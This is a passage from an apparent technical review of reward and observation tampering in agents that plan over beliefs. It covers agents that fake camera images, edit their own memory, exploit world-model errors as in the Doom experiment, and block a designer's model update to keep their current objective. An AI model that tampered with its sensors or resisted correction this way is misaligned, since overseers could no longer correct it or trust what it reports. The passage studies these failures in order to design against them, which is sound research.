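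Another option is to give the reward once, when the belief first reaches the threshold, and end the task there. The agent then has no future reward that unfavourable evidence could reduce. But the reward depends on the belief at that moment, and even a perfectly calibrated agent's belief may have a 20 per cent chance of being wrong.

### Rewards for certainty

Researchers in planning and robotics have studied belief-based rewards as a way to make agents gather information, rather than as a defence against tampering. In *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010) introduced the ρ-POMDP, a POMDP whose reward can be any function ρ of the belief. They acknowledge the objection that information is always a means to some further end, which an ordinary reward could describe, but reply that designers sometimes separate the search for information from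 its use. In surveillance or exploration, for instance, the designer may not know what the agent will find, so can't say in advance how it should react.

They also give the example of an agent that has to find a hidden object. It can do this without seeing the object, by searching every place but one. A reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot capture this success, because success here depends on what the agent knows.

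A common choice for ρ is the negative entropy,

ρ(b) = log₂(number of states) + Σₛ b(s) × log₂ b(s),

which is 0 when all states are equally likely and highest when the agent is certain of one of them. For the question of whether the diamond is in the goal area, it runs from 0 at a belief of 0.5 to 1 at either extreme. An agent with a belief of 0.2 has a reward of 0.28, and a look through the 95 per cent camera raises the expected reward to 0.77. This agent has a strong reason to keep its lens clear. However, it earns as much for being certain that the goal area is empty as for being certain that the diamond is there, so it has no reason to move the diamond.

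Designers can therefore combine the two aims. *No Compromise in Solution Quality* (2023) uses a reward of the form

(1 − λ) × (expected reward from the state) + λ × (reward for information),

where λ sets the weight of information. Too large a λ leads to odd behaviour. Take an agent that is certain the goal area is empty and can make one blind push that works half the time. Pushing is worth (1 − λ) × 0.5, because the agent would then be completely unsure of the result. Doing nothing is worth λ, because it would remain certain. If λ is above one third, the agent leaves the diamond where it is.

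There is no general rule for choosing ρ. According to *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026), the choice "remains heuristic and environment-specific". One common option the paper lists is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a target belief, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Rewarding an agent for being close to the belief that the diamond is in place can make it avoid evidence, even though this may sound like a natural way to state the task. The divergence is convex in the agent's belief, so a reward for keeping it small is concave. If the target is certainty that the diamond is there, the reward can be the natural logarithm of b. An agent with a belief of 0.5 then expects a reward of −0.69 if it does not look and −1.52 if it does.

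The shape of the reward also determines which planning methods work. Standard POMDP planners represent the value of a belief as the highest of a set of linear functions. Araya-López and colleagues prove that if ρ is convex, the value function is convex for any number of steps ahead, so these planners need only limited changes. The last reward in the table already has the right form, since it is the higher of two linear functions, 0 and 5b − 4. The negative entropy is curved, so Araya-López and colleagues approximate it by the highest of a set of tangents, which never overstates it. The error shrinks as the tangents are taken at more closely spaced beliefs, and discounting keeps the total error over time bounded. *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions For Scaling Up Active Perception* (2020) uses the same approximation for agents whose only task is to gather information.

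Thresholds and concave rewards need other methods. In *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning*, Thomas, Hutin and Buffet (2021) use tree search, which estimates the value of each action by simulating many possible futures. In one of their examples, an agent monitors a museum and gets a reward whenever the probability it assigns to a visitor being in some location exceeds a set level. An ordinary simulation follows a single possible state, which isn't enough to compute a belief, so theirs also carries a group of sampled states. They prove that this method converges to near-optimal values if ρ is continuous, which excludes the museum reward because it jumps at the threshold. A slower version that computes exact beliefs requires only that ρ be bounded. *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (2025) extends tree search with belief-based rewards to continuous states, actions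 and observations.

Thomas and colleagues also want to handle tasks in which an agent should learn some facts while learning little about confidential ones, as a medical or household system might. A planner that accepts any ρ will optimise a reward for avoiding evidence as readily as one for seeking it, so the designer's choice of ρ is the only protection against an agent that avoids evidence.

### Rewards on the whole history

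A reward function can also depend directly on the history of actions and observations. Everitt and colleagues show (Claim 7) that some history-based reward avoids the tampering problem whenever a deterministic policy exists that reliably performs the task. Because the history contains every action and the observations before it, the function can give reward only until the agent first deviates from that policy. In the gridworld, it would reward only an agent that takes one step up, moves to the right and then stops. Visiting the diamond-faking tile would end the reward, whatever the camera showed afterwards.

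This proof is of little practical use to a designer. She would have to know the right policy in advance, and it would usually be easier to program that policy than to reward it. She wants a reward for success, however the agent achieves it, and an agent that finds an efficient way to do so. The condition in the claim can also fail, because in a random or unfamiliar environment even the best policy needs observations that carry information about the task. And a history-based reward offers no general protection against reward function tampering, because once the agent has installed a new reward function, the old one can no longer penalise it.

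Every belief-based reward is equivalent to some history-based one, since the agent computes its belief from its history. Some history-based rewards have no belief-based equivalent, because many histories can lead to the same belief. For example, one agent may put the diamond in place on its first push and another on its tenth, and both may end up equally sure of where it is. A reward based only on that belief would be the same for both agents. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the best reward functions may use both the history and the belief, and they leave it to experiments to show whether history-based or belief-based rewards are easier to design or train with.

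Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study AIXI agents that maximise a utility defined over entire histories, a class that includes an earlier proposal by Hibbard. They show that some of these utilities have no best policy. Suppose an agent earns 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t, and nothing if it never presses it. Pressing one step later always earns more, but never pressing earns nothing. A belief-based reward could have the same flaw if the agent could collect it only once, at a time of its choice, and its belief kept rising towards certainty without reaching it.

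Wyeth and Hutter avoid such cases by requiring the utility to be continuous, meaning that a long enough opening stretch of any history determines its utility to within any chosen margin. A discounted sum of bounded rewards is continuous if each reward is computed from the history so far, so belief-based rewards of this kind have an optimal policy even if they use a threshold. The designer must also decide what utility to assign a history that ends early, because some of AIXI's candidate environments make predictions for only a finite number of steps. Wyeth and Hutter compare treating such an ending as the agent's death with treating it as ignorance about what follows, in which case the agent assumes the worst.

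### Tasks with several stages

A reward machine is a compromise between rewarding the present state and rewarding the whole history. It is a small diagram of a task's stages, with rules for moving between them, and the reward depends on these moves. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must fetch coffee and take it to an office. The agent's position does not show whether it has the coffee, but the machine tracks this with four stages: no coffee, coffee, success and failure.

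If the sensors are noisy, the agent cannot be sure which stage it has reached, so it keeps a belief over the stages. Parac and colleagues then pay it for changes in that belief:

reward = (change in probability of success) − (change in probability of failure).

Over an episode, the intermediate beliefs cancel out, so an agent that starts out certain that it has neither succeeded nor failed receives a total reward equal to its final probability of success minus its final probability of failure. The reward is linear in the belief, so making an observation should not raise its expected value.

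In practice, the agent can increase its reward by repeating an observation, because Parac and colleagues' update treats every sensor reading as independent evidence. Suppose a coffee sensor is right 99 per cent of the time, and coffee is available in 2 of the 108 cells of the grid. When the sensor first detects coffee, the agent's probability of having it rises to 0.65. If the agent then walks into a wall twice, it stays in the same cell and gets the same reading each time. The update raises the probability to 0.88 and then 0.96, although the agent has learned nothing new. If the agent then went to the office and recognised the office without error, it would collect a reward of about 0.96 instead of 0.65. Parac and colleagues acknowledge the overestimate but report that it made little practical difference in their experiments.

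In other experiments it did make a difference. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, built a mining task in which a robot has to dig up gold and deliver it to a depot, but can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. If the robot thinks a cell has a 0.3 probability of yielding gold, digging there repeatedly shouldn't change that probability, because the cell yields gold every time or never. An update that treats the digs as independent raises the robot's probability of having gold to 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k digs, which passes 0.9 at the seventh. The robot with this update kept digging at the same cell.

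In a second task, an agent had to make sure a kitchen was clean before leaving the house. With the same faulty update, it often stayed in the foyer without ever looking into the kitchen, while its belief that the chores were done kept rising. Li and colleagues trained these agents on the true reward and used the belief only as an input to the policy. An agent rewarded for that belief would have had a direct incentive to behave this way.

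Rounding beliefs to yes or no caused other failures. In a driving task, Li and colleagues' agent with rounded beliefs often reversed through a red light whose colour its forward-facing camera could not see. Parac and colleagues tested cut-offs on sensors with 80 per cent confidence. A cut-off of 0.7 worked well, but one of 0.9 rejected every detection, so the agent could not learn the task. They also end an episode once the combined probability of success and failure reaches 0.5. When they made all the relevant sensors noisy, small chances of a false success added up over successive steps and could end episodes too early. A reward machine their system learned from noisy data did better in this test than a correct one written by hand, because these chances built up more slowly.

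To avoid double counting, Li and colleagues train a model that estimates the stage from the whole history, so that it can learn when repeated readings carry no new information. With this model, the robot in the mining task dug in several different cells, and the agents in all four environments performed about as well as ones that knew the true stage. However, the designer needs examples labelled with the true stage to train the model, and she may not be able to collect enough for stages that the agent rarely reaches.

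## Protecting the process that forms the beliefs

In Li and colleagues' mining and kitchen tasks, a faulty update made the agents more confident of success although they had learned nothing new. An agent that can alter its own memory could deliberately produce the same false confidence. This is belief tampering, in which the agent changes what it will later believe about the diamond without moving the diamond. Whether a belief-based reward gives the agent a reason to do this depends on whether it compares plans using its present beliefs about the future or the beliefs its future self will hold.

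### Present expectations and future beliefs

Take the agent from the taped-camera example, which has a belief of 0.2 and time for one action. Suppose that it can also edit its memory, after which it will be certain that the diamond is already there. There are two ways to score a plan:

present expectation = Σₛ P(s | history so far, plan) × R(s)

future belief = expected value of Σₛ b′(s) × R(s)

In both, P is the agent's current forecast, s is the state at the time of the reward, and b′ is the belief the agent will actually hold then.

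| Action | Scored by present expectation | Scored by future belief |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Edit memory | 0.2 | 1 |
| Push the diamond | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Under the first score, the agent pushes the diamond, because editing its memory would not move the diamond and so its present forecast of success from editing stays at 0.2. Under the second score, the agent edits its memory, because its future self will then be certain of success.

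The two scores agree as long as the future self has a complete record of what happened and applies Bayes' rule with the present model. The calculation for the taped camera relied on this update being intact, but an agent that edits its memory interferes with the update.

In the 2019 version of their paper, Everitt and colleagues compare belief tampering to Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment in which a person can choose to believe that the world is perfect. They argue that none of the agents in their paper would make this choice (Claim 11), because each selects its action using its current beliefs about future states. The action can affect only the agent's later beliefs, which play no part in the selection. They conclude that an agent with belief-based rewards has no incentive to tamper with the inputs of its reward function, since those inputs are its beliefs (Claim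 12).

A causal influence diagram only partly supports the argument. The diagram already represents what the agent believes about the world, so a node for those beliefs would have to contain the whole diagram. Everitt and colleagues instead use a node for the agent's memory, I₂, which they note covers many but not all types of belief tampering. The only path from the memory to a later reward is I₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃, so the agent's only incentive is to keep the memory informative, as with the camera.

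Adding a second action and a second reward shows the harm a false memory can do. If the agent does nothing at first and then pushes, the diamond is in place at the second reward with probability 0.9. If it edits its memory first, it will later think the work is finished and leave the diamond alone, so the probability stays at 0.2. The edit therefore scores 0.7 lower than waiting and pushing when the agent evaluates both plans by its present expectation.

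All of these agents are model-based, meaning that they plan with a model of the world. Everitt and colleagues say that the question may be subtler for model-free agents, which learn which actions to repeat from the rewards they receive. If a model-free agent's reward is its own later belief, and it happens to edit its memory once during training, it receives a reward of 1, and training makes it more likely to edit its memory again. Networks trained on their own confidence face a similar danger.

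### When a new model reverses the objective

The 2019 design forecasts states and then scores them, which is difficult if the model has no explicit states. In the 2021 version, Everitt and colleagues apply the reward function directly to the belief state, the model's internal record of what it believes.

This makes the reward depend on how the predictive model encodes its beliefs. In the paper's example, one model represents 90 per cent confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). If state 1 means that the diamond is in the goal area, and the reward is the first number, an agent with the first model receives 0.9 when it is 90 per cent sure of success. With the second model, the same reward function gives the agent 0.1, and the agent can raise its reward by pushing the diamond out of the goal area.

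The agent could cause such a change by tampering, but so could further training of the predictive model. Either way, the agent becomes time-inconsistent, meaning that its later actions serve a different objective from its earlier ones and may undo them.

### Optimising the current reward function

The same difficulty arises when the reward function itself changes, and Everitt and colleagues adapt their remedy from that case. They trace the remedy to Schmidhuber's work on the Gödel machine. The agent simulates the future each plan would bring about and scores it with its current reward function, even if the plan would replace that function along the way.

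The gridworld for reward function tampering has two extra tiles. Standing on one switches the reward for a diamond in the goal area between +1 and −1, and standing on the other does the same for a rock. At the start, a diamond is worth +1 and a rock −1. A standard agent steps on the rock tile to make rocks worth +1, then fills the goal area with both diamonds and rocks, so that one of each gives a reward of 2 at every time step. An agent that optimises its current reward function still values a rock at −1, so it scores the same result as 1 − 1 = 0 and prefers to bring only the diamond, for a reward of 1.

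To score plans with a fixed reward function, the agent needs query access to that function, meaning it can compute the reward for any imagined situation without bringing it about. This is usually feasible because the reward function is a program. A belief-based reward function takes the belief states of a particular predictive model as input, so the agent must represent imagined situations as belief states of that model. It therefore has to hold the model fixed too when it scores a plan.

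Holding both fixed determines how the agent scores its later actions, but not which actions it expects its later self to take. If someone is about to replace its predictive model, the agent can plan on the new model guiding its later actions, or it can plan as if the current one always will. Everitt and colleagues call the first kind of agent time-inconsistency-considering (TI-considering) and the second TI-ignoring.

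### Resisting an update or ignoring it

Suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure that the diamond is in the goal area. Tonight its designer will install a retrained model that swaps the two numbers in the belief state, but she has forgotten to adjust the reward function. Tomorrow the agent will push the diamond out, leaving a 10 per cent chance that it is in the goal area. The agent can block the update for a penalty c.

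A TI-considering agent predicts all this. Allowing the update is worth 0.1 and blocking it is worth 0.9 − c, so the agent blocks it for any cost below 0.8. In the causal influence diagram, this motive is the path

A₁ → predictive model at step 2 → A₂ → B₃ → R₃,

where B₃ is the belief that the present model would form at step 3. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a TI-considering agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model (Claim 8). It could also preserve its objective by letting the update through and making a matching change to the reward function. To find such a plan, it must also take into account how changes to its reward function would affect its later actions.

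A TI-ignoring agent expects to choose tomorrow's actions using its present model. It values allowing the update at 0.9 and blocking it at 0.9 − c, so it will not give up any reward to block the update. According to Claim 9, a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its predictive model. The designer must also make the agent plan as if its later selves will not use their new models as information about the world. A retrained model contains traces of its training data, so an agent that expected to consult it could have a reason to make it more informative.

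In this example the TI-considering agent prevents a disaster, but the same motive can lead it to protect an inaccurate model. If the current model is wrong and the retrained one is right, the agent still judges the retrained model's choices by the current model's forecasts. Where the two models disagree, it expects its corrected self to act badly, so it has reason to resist the correction.

The TI-ignoring agent tolerates corrections, a property that Everitt and colleagues call weak corrigibility in the 2019 version. Strong corrigibility also requires the agent to help keep the designer's means of correction working and to avoid changes that would be hard to reverse. TI-ignoring agents often do neither. For example, such an agent might be able to start a diamond-making process that nobody can stop. Even if it predicts that the designer wants only a million diamonds and will change its reward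 function once she has them, it starts the process, because its current reward function rewards diamonds and it ignores the coming change.

The TI-ignoring agent is also careless with its own model. Suppose a shortcut to the goal area runs past a strong magnet that would scramble the agent's memory. The agent plans as if its present model will choose all its later actions, so it counts the time saved but not the damage. It has equally little reason to guard the model against a saboteur. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent can both protect itself and stay open to correction only if it can tell which changes come from its designer. However, an agent can be TI-considering about its predictive model and TI-ignoring about its reward function, or the reverse.

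It can also be hard to train an agent to ignore the effects of an update, because those effects are real and the agent may learn about them from experience. SARSA, a standard learning method, estimates the value of an action from what the agent actually does next, including any change in its behaviour after an update, so it may naturally produce a TI-considering agent. Q-learning, another standard method, estimates that value as if the agent will take the best available action next, so it may naturally produce a TI-ignoring agent.

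Hibbard had already reached a result of the TI-considering kind in *Model-based Utility Functions*. His Proposition 4 is that an agent able to modify its own utility function will not choose to do so. If the agent switches from utility function u to u′, its later actions will maximise u′. If it keeps u, it can take those same actions or ones that score higher under u. Since the agent uses u to decide whether to switch, it cannot rate switching as an improvement.

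Hibbard's result requires that the agent scores outcomes with its present utility function, correctly predicts how its modified self would act, and can work out the best actions for u. The world must also respond only to the agent's actions, not to the utility function behind them. Everitt and colleagues cite the result as one of several formal confirmations of Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that agents have an incentive to preserve their reward functions. The result is reassuring about changes the agent might make to itself, but less so about whether it would accept correction, because the designer's changes look no better by the agent's present standard than its own would.

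In Hibbard's design, the utility function is computed from the internal variables of the learned program, so replacing the program can change the objective even if the utility function stays the same. Proposition 4 gives the agent no reason to refuse a better program, as long as the designer's description still identifies the right variable in it. If the description identifies the wrong variable, the agent has the same problem as the one with the swapped numbers.

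### Planning with the current model and reward function

Everitt and colleagues' Algorithm 7 combines belief-based rewards with optimisation of the current reward function, for a TI-ignoring agent. At time t the agent has a belief state bₜ, a predictive model Mₜ and a reward function Rₜ. For every policy π that it could follow until the last time step m, it computes

V(π) = E[Rₜ(Bₜ₊₁) + … + Rₜ(Bₘ) | bₜ, Mₜ, π].

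The agent uses Mₜ to forecast the belief states each policy would lead to, applies Rₜ to each forecast and adds up the results. It then takes the first action of the policy with the highest expected total. At the next time step it repeats the search, using whatever model and reward function it has by then.

The formula uses the model and reward function from time t even for later belief states, which removes the gain from tampering. Suppose the agent has a belief of 0.2 and one action left. If it pushes, Mₜ predicts an average belief of 0.9. If it edits its memory, the predicted belief stays at 0.2, because the edit provides no evidence about the diamond. Installing a model that always indicates success or a reward function that always returns 1 is also worth 0.2.

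Algorithm 7 is close to a design that Everitt and colleagues warned against in 2019. They wrote that one could build an agent that wants to tamper with its beliefs by having it predict its future mental states and assign rewards to those. Algorithm 7 also assigns rewards to predicted belief states, but it uses the beliefs Mₜ would form from the evidence rather than the beliefs that the agent's altered memory or model will contain. If the reward is linear in the belief and Mₜ updates correctly, the total is the same as under present expectation.

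An engineer could easily lose this protection. Suppose she trains a network to forecast belief states using recordings of the agent's actual memory over time. If some recordings include memory edits, the network learns that an edit makes the agent certain of success, and the same formula then gives the edit a value of 1.

Everitt and colleagues also draw the combined agent as a single causal influence diagram. The agent's actions can affect its next predictive model, but no path leads from that model to the rewards the agent is planning for. A path does lead from its actions through the sensors to its observations, beliefs and reward, so the diagram alone cannot rule out observation tampering. To rule it out, the designer still has to rely on the calculation for the taped camera and its conditions.

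### Where the assumptions fail

Claims 8 and 9 both assume a fixed reward function. Algorithm 7 partly relaxes this assumption, because the agent gains nothing by planning to change its reward function. But if the predictive model keeps learning, a fixed reward function may gradually stop interpreting it correctly. The designer must then update the two together, and Claim 9 does not help her do this. A TI-ignoring agent will not prevent a mismatch, although it will not cause one in order to gain reward.

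The claims also assume that the predictive model is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if anyone else can read the agent's beliefs. Suppose a second robot can read the agent's memory and tries to bring a replacement whenever the memory records the diamond as lost. If the agent pushes the diamond, a diamond ends up in the goal area with probability 0.9. If it instead edits its memory to record the diamond as lost, the probability is 0.95. The edit therefore scores higher by present expectation, because it changes the actual state of the goal area. The model also stops being private if a designer inspects the agent's beliefs and steps in when they look wrong.

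Research on embedded agents, which are part of the world they reason about, explains why privacy is hard to guarantee. The standard AIXI agent is not embedded. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe it as a "Cartesian dualist" whose policy nothing in the environment can overwrite. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is simulating him. In contrast, the computations of an agent that runs on a computer are physical events that other things can observe and alter.

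*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict one another. To predict another agent well, each must consider that the other is forming beliefs about it. Much of the earlier work the paper builds on assumes that agents can read each other's source code, which would completely expose the predictive model. But agents can also be predictable without this access, for example because they are copies of the same base model. If retraining an agent changes what others expect of it, they may act differently before it does anything.

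Shared origins create another problem that a causal diagram does not show. Meulemans and colleagues use the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which two identical copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate. Both do better if both cooperate, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other chooses. An agent defects if it considers only the causal effects of its action. Their embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose, and cooperates. Everitt and colleagues test for directed paths from actions to rewards, and there is no such path between the two copies. An agent that reasons from evidence could therefore have reasons to alter its model, or to leave it alone, that this test would not detect.

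Making the agent model itself as part of the world does not automatically fix this. Wyeth and Hutter analyse a variant of AIXI that predicts its actions and inputs as a single sequence. They test it in a very simple environment, where each input copies the agent's last action. For some action sequences, the probability the variant assigns to the correct inputs falls towards zero as the sequence grows, whereas for ordinary AIXI it stays above a fixed positive level. A rescaled version does learn every deterministic environment, though they doubt that this extends to random ones. The failure also requires an adversary to choose the actions, and they do not know whether the agent would ever choose them itself. They think more highly of reflective AIXI, whose candidate environments can contain other agents of its own kind, but it assumes unlimited computing power.

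### Plans that exploit the model's errors

An agent can expect a high reward without tampering with its beliefs if its planner exploits an error in its model. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a small controller inside a neural network that had learned to imitate a level of the video game Doom where the player has to dodge fireballs. The controller learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting. The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), reports that it could also extinguish fireballs that had begun to form. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that the real game has no such mechanism.

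The effect was strongest when Ha and Schmidhuber set the network's temperature, which controls the randomness of its predictions, very low. The simulated monsters then never fired, whatever the controller did, and the controller usually got the perfect score of 2,100. In the real game it did worse than random moves, which scored 210 on average. A higher temperature made the errors harder to exploit, but too high a temperature made the simulated game too difficult to learn from.

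Everitt and colleagues say that this apparent counterexample to Claim 11 concerns a different agent. In Claim 11, the agent is the whole system, planner and world model together, and it has no incentive to corrupt its own beliefs. In the Doom experiment, the agent is only the controller, and the world model is its environment. The controller may well have bad incentives towards the model, just as any agent may exploit a flaw in its environment. The distinction is sound, but it only partly reassures the designer, because a belief-based reward computed inside a faulty model can be high even when the diamond is nowhere near the goal area.

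Everitt and colleagues also suggest that this failure may be more benign than tampering, since an agent that plans with a faulty model is usually ineffective. The controller that failed at Doom fits this description. However, *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) mentions a robotaxi that had no model of a pedestrian trapped beneath it and kept driving, dragging the person along. The car was wrong about one fact but competent in most respects, and an agent whose model is wrong only about its sensors would be in a similar position.

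*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that such errors are almost unavoidable. It calls a model exploitable if one policy is better than another in the model but worse in reality. If the agent can choose from a set of policies that includes every slight variation of some randomised policy, the model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies in the set exactly as reality does, or either the model or reality gives them all the same value. The proof shows that if no small change of policy improves the result in the model and worsens it in reality, the two rankings must be identical. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not help.

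Many of these reversals may be too small to matter, so the paper also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan before large ones become possible. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let δ be the largest error in the probability that the model gives to any set of next states. The designer ignores a reversal unless the two policies differ by more than ε both in the model and in reality. No larger reversal can occur if the planning horizon is at most

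H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

The horizon H is 1/(1 − γ), where each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, H is 11 steps. Cutting the error to a quarter extends H only to 21 steps.

The theorems cover worlds with finitely many, fully visible states, so they do not apply directly to an agent that plans over beliefs. They also don't show that a planner will find a reversal, only that one exists. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on one simulated task, swinging up a two-link pendulum. It attributes this to a short prediction horizon and to replanning at every step, which corrects some errors before they accumulate. Algorithm 7 also replans at every step, but it looks ahead to the end of the episode.

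In robotics, the problem has become more pressing as researchers train policies inside learned video simulators. *WoVR* (2026) warns that prediction errors accumulate in these simulators, which the policy can exploit. Its successor, *WoVR+* (2026), lists shorter simulated runs and repeated refinement of the world model among current remedies, but says the reliability of the whole process has not been studied enough.

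The usual defence is pessimism, which penalises the agent for entering situations where the model is uncertain. This works in some settings, but the agent also avoids unfamiliar situations that would have been useful. Bhamidipaty and colleagues instead propose repairing the model by showing people pairs of predicted sequences, mostly from situations where the model is least certain, and asking which is more physically realistic. If people were asked which sequence does the task better, they might pick one in which the agent reaches its goal by passing through a wall.

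In ten-by-ten mazes, 1,600 such comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent, compared with 93.2 per cent when the comparisons came equally from all situations. A program that knew the true rules supplied the answers, so the experiment does not show how well people would do. It also measured the model's accuracy, not whether an agent stopped exploiting the model's errors.

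Each round of retraining to repair the model can change how the network encodes its beliefs, so the designer has to check each time that the belief-based reward function still decodes them correctly. Otherwise, a repair that improves every prediction could still change the encoding of the same belief from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9) and reverse the agent's goal.

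## Handling doubt about how the sensors work

An agent that has taped a picture over its own lens knows to ignore the picture, but other kinds of tampering are harder to recognise. For example, the agent may find an action that makes a diamond appear on camera but not know whether the action moved a diamond or only altered the image. Its reward then depends on how likely it thinks each explanation is, so it has to infer the state and the observation model together.

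### One belief over the world and the sensors

Let θ stand for how the sensors currently work, including any interference. The agent's belief b(s, θ) is now the probability that the world is in state s and the sensors work in way θ. After action a and observation o, the new belief in the pair (s′, θ′) is proportional to

P(o | s′, θ′) × Σₛ,θ T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) × b(s, θ).

The transition function T now covers what the agent does to its sensors as well as what it does to the world. The reward still depends only on the state:

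reward = Σₛ,θ b(s, θ) × R(s).

The calculation for the taped camera still works with the pair (s, θ) in place of the state, so the agent can't expect to raise its reward just by choosing what to see. But this protects the designer only from tampering that the agent recognises. If the agent is wrong about what an action does, its forecast and expected reward are also wrong.

Suppose the goal area is empty. The agent can push the diamond in, which works with probability 0.9, or step on an unfamiliar tile that makes a diamond appear on camera. It gives probability 0.95 to "the tile delivers a diamond" and 0.05 to "the tile fakes the picture". The camera shows a diamond in both cases, so after stepping on the tile the agent's belief in a diamond is

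(0.95 × 1) / (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 1) = 0.95.

The tile earns 0.95 and the push earns 0.9, so the agent uses the tile. If the tile is a fake, the agent will use it in every episode, collect 0.95 each time and never deliver a diamond. More pictures won't help, because both explanations predict the same pictures.

A touch sensor in the goal area can help distinguish a real diamond from a fake picture of one. Suppose the sensor is correct 90 per cent of the time. If the picture is fake, the sensor will probably report no diamond. One such reading lowers the agent's belief that the diamond is there from 0.95 to 0.095/0.14, or about 0.68, which is enough to make the agent go back and push. A second independent reading of no diamond lowers it to 0.0095/0.05, or 0.19.

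The agent also has a reason to check, provided it has time to act on the result. With probability 0.86, the sensor shows a diamond and the belief rises to about 0.994. Otherwise the agent pushes, which gives 0.9. The average is 0.98, compared with 0.95 without the check. The designer gains far more when the tile is a fake, because checking raises the real chance of success from 0 to 0.81.

These figures assume that the second reading is independent of the first. If the sensor repeats its previous reading half the time, regardless of what is there, two "no diamond" reports lower the belief only to 0.55. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025), which concerns defending computers against attackers, treats an extra detector as a reduction in error rates. It adds that a model with several detectors needs probabilities for the correlations between them, which may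 depend on the defender's actions. The same is true of an agent that can tamper, since one action may corrupt several sensors at once.

For example, the agent might split its 0.05 probability into 0.04 for a tile that fakes only the picture and 0.01 for one that fakes the touch readings too. However often the touch sensor reports a diamond, the agent's belief that the diamond is real can't rise above 0.95/0.96, or about 0.99. But if the tile does fake both, the agent will end up about 99 per cent sure of a diamond that isn't there.

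### Why an optimiser favours its own mistakes

When the agent has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong about a tile, using it is the better policy if 95 out of 100 such tiles really do deliver. But that rate may not hold for the tiles the agent picks, because it doesn't come across its options at random. It searches for the action with the highest forecast, and a forecast can be high because the action works or because the model overrates it.

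Suppose a room has 100 ways to fake the picture. The agent's model recognises each fake with probability 0.98, independently of the others, and assigns any fake it misses a 0.95 chance of delivering a diamond. The model misses at least one fake with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.87, and the agent will then prefer that fake to the honest push. A model that is wrong about only 2 per cent of the fakes therefore leads the agent to choose a fake about 87 per cent of the time. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller came to exploit the flaws in its simulated Doom in the same way.

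A Bayesian agent with the right prior would avoid the curse. Suppose the room also has one tile that really delivers, and the agent knows how common fakes are. There are on average 100 × 0.02 = 2 convincing fakes for every real delivery, so the agent should give any apparent delivery a one-third probability of being real, and push instead. To do this, the agent needs a good estimate of how many fakes exist. That estimate has to be revised as the agent becomes more capable, because it can then search more actions, which may include more ways of fooling itself.

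### Rewards that no experiment can reveal

With only a camera, the agent on the tile faces a problem that no amount of experience would solve. Vanessa Kosoy analyses such problems in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*. In her simplest example, two actions lead to two different states that look exactly alike. One state is worth 1 and the other 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. It knows where each action leads and can always undo a mistake, yet it can never learn which action to prefer.

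A belief-based reward makes this failure easy to miss. If the agent thinks both possibilities are equally likely, its reward is 0.5 at every step, whatever it does. Kosoy shows that replacing the true reward with its expected value doesn't change any policy's expected utility under the agent's prior. It does change the regret, which is how much utility the agent loses compared with a reference agent that knows the true environment from the start. Under the true reward, the reference agent gets 1 per step and the learner averages 0.5, so the regret is 0.5 per step. Under the expected reward, the reference agent is scored as if it didn't know which state was the good one, so it also gets 0.5 and the regret is zero.

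The tile has the same effect on a smaller scale. It is a fake with probability 0.05, and an agent that knew it was fake would push and succeed nine times in ten. The expected regret is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 per episode and never shrinks. Regret on the belief-based reward is zero, so a designer who judged learning by it would conclude that the agent had nothing left to learn.

Kosoy solves this by restricting what the reward can depend on. She describes a situation by the probability of everything the agent could go on to observe under each way of acting. Two situations with the same probabilities count as the same "instrumental state". An instrumental reward function is a continuous, affine function of this state, where affine means that a probabilistic mixture of states gets the corresponding mixture of their rewards. She proves that a reward function has this form if and only if some experiment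 that is certain to end gives an unbiased estimate of what the reward was when the experiment began.

The touch sensor provides such an experiment. The agent can score a "diamond" reading as 1.125 and a "no diamond" reading as −0.125. If a diamond is there, the average score is 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1. If not, it is 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0. No such scoring exists for the camera, because it shows the same picture whether or not the diamond is there.

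Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, rely on a related requirement. They estimate rewards from records in which a hidden factor influenced both the actions and the results, such as when a doctor chose treatments based on unrecorded symptoms. Other recorded variables can stand in for the hidden factor if certain matrices of probabilities are invertible, which roughly means that different hidden conditions produce different patterns in those variables. In the tile example, the camera's matrix has two identical rows, so it has no inverse. However, their method uses data from someone else's past behaviour, in a setting where nobody tampers with the recorded variables.

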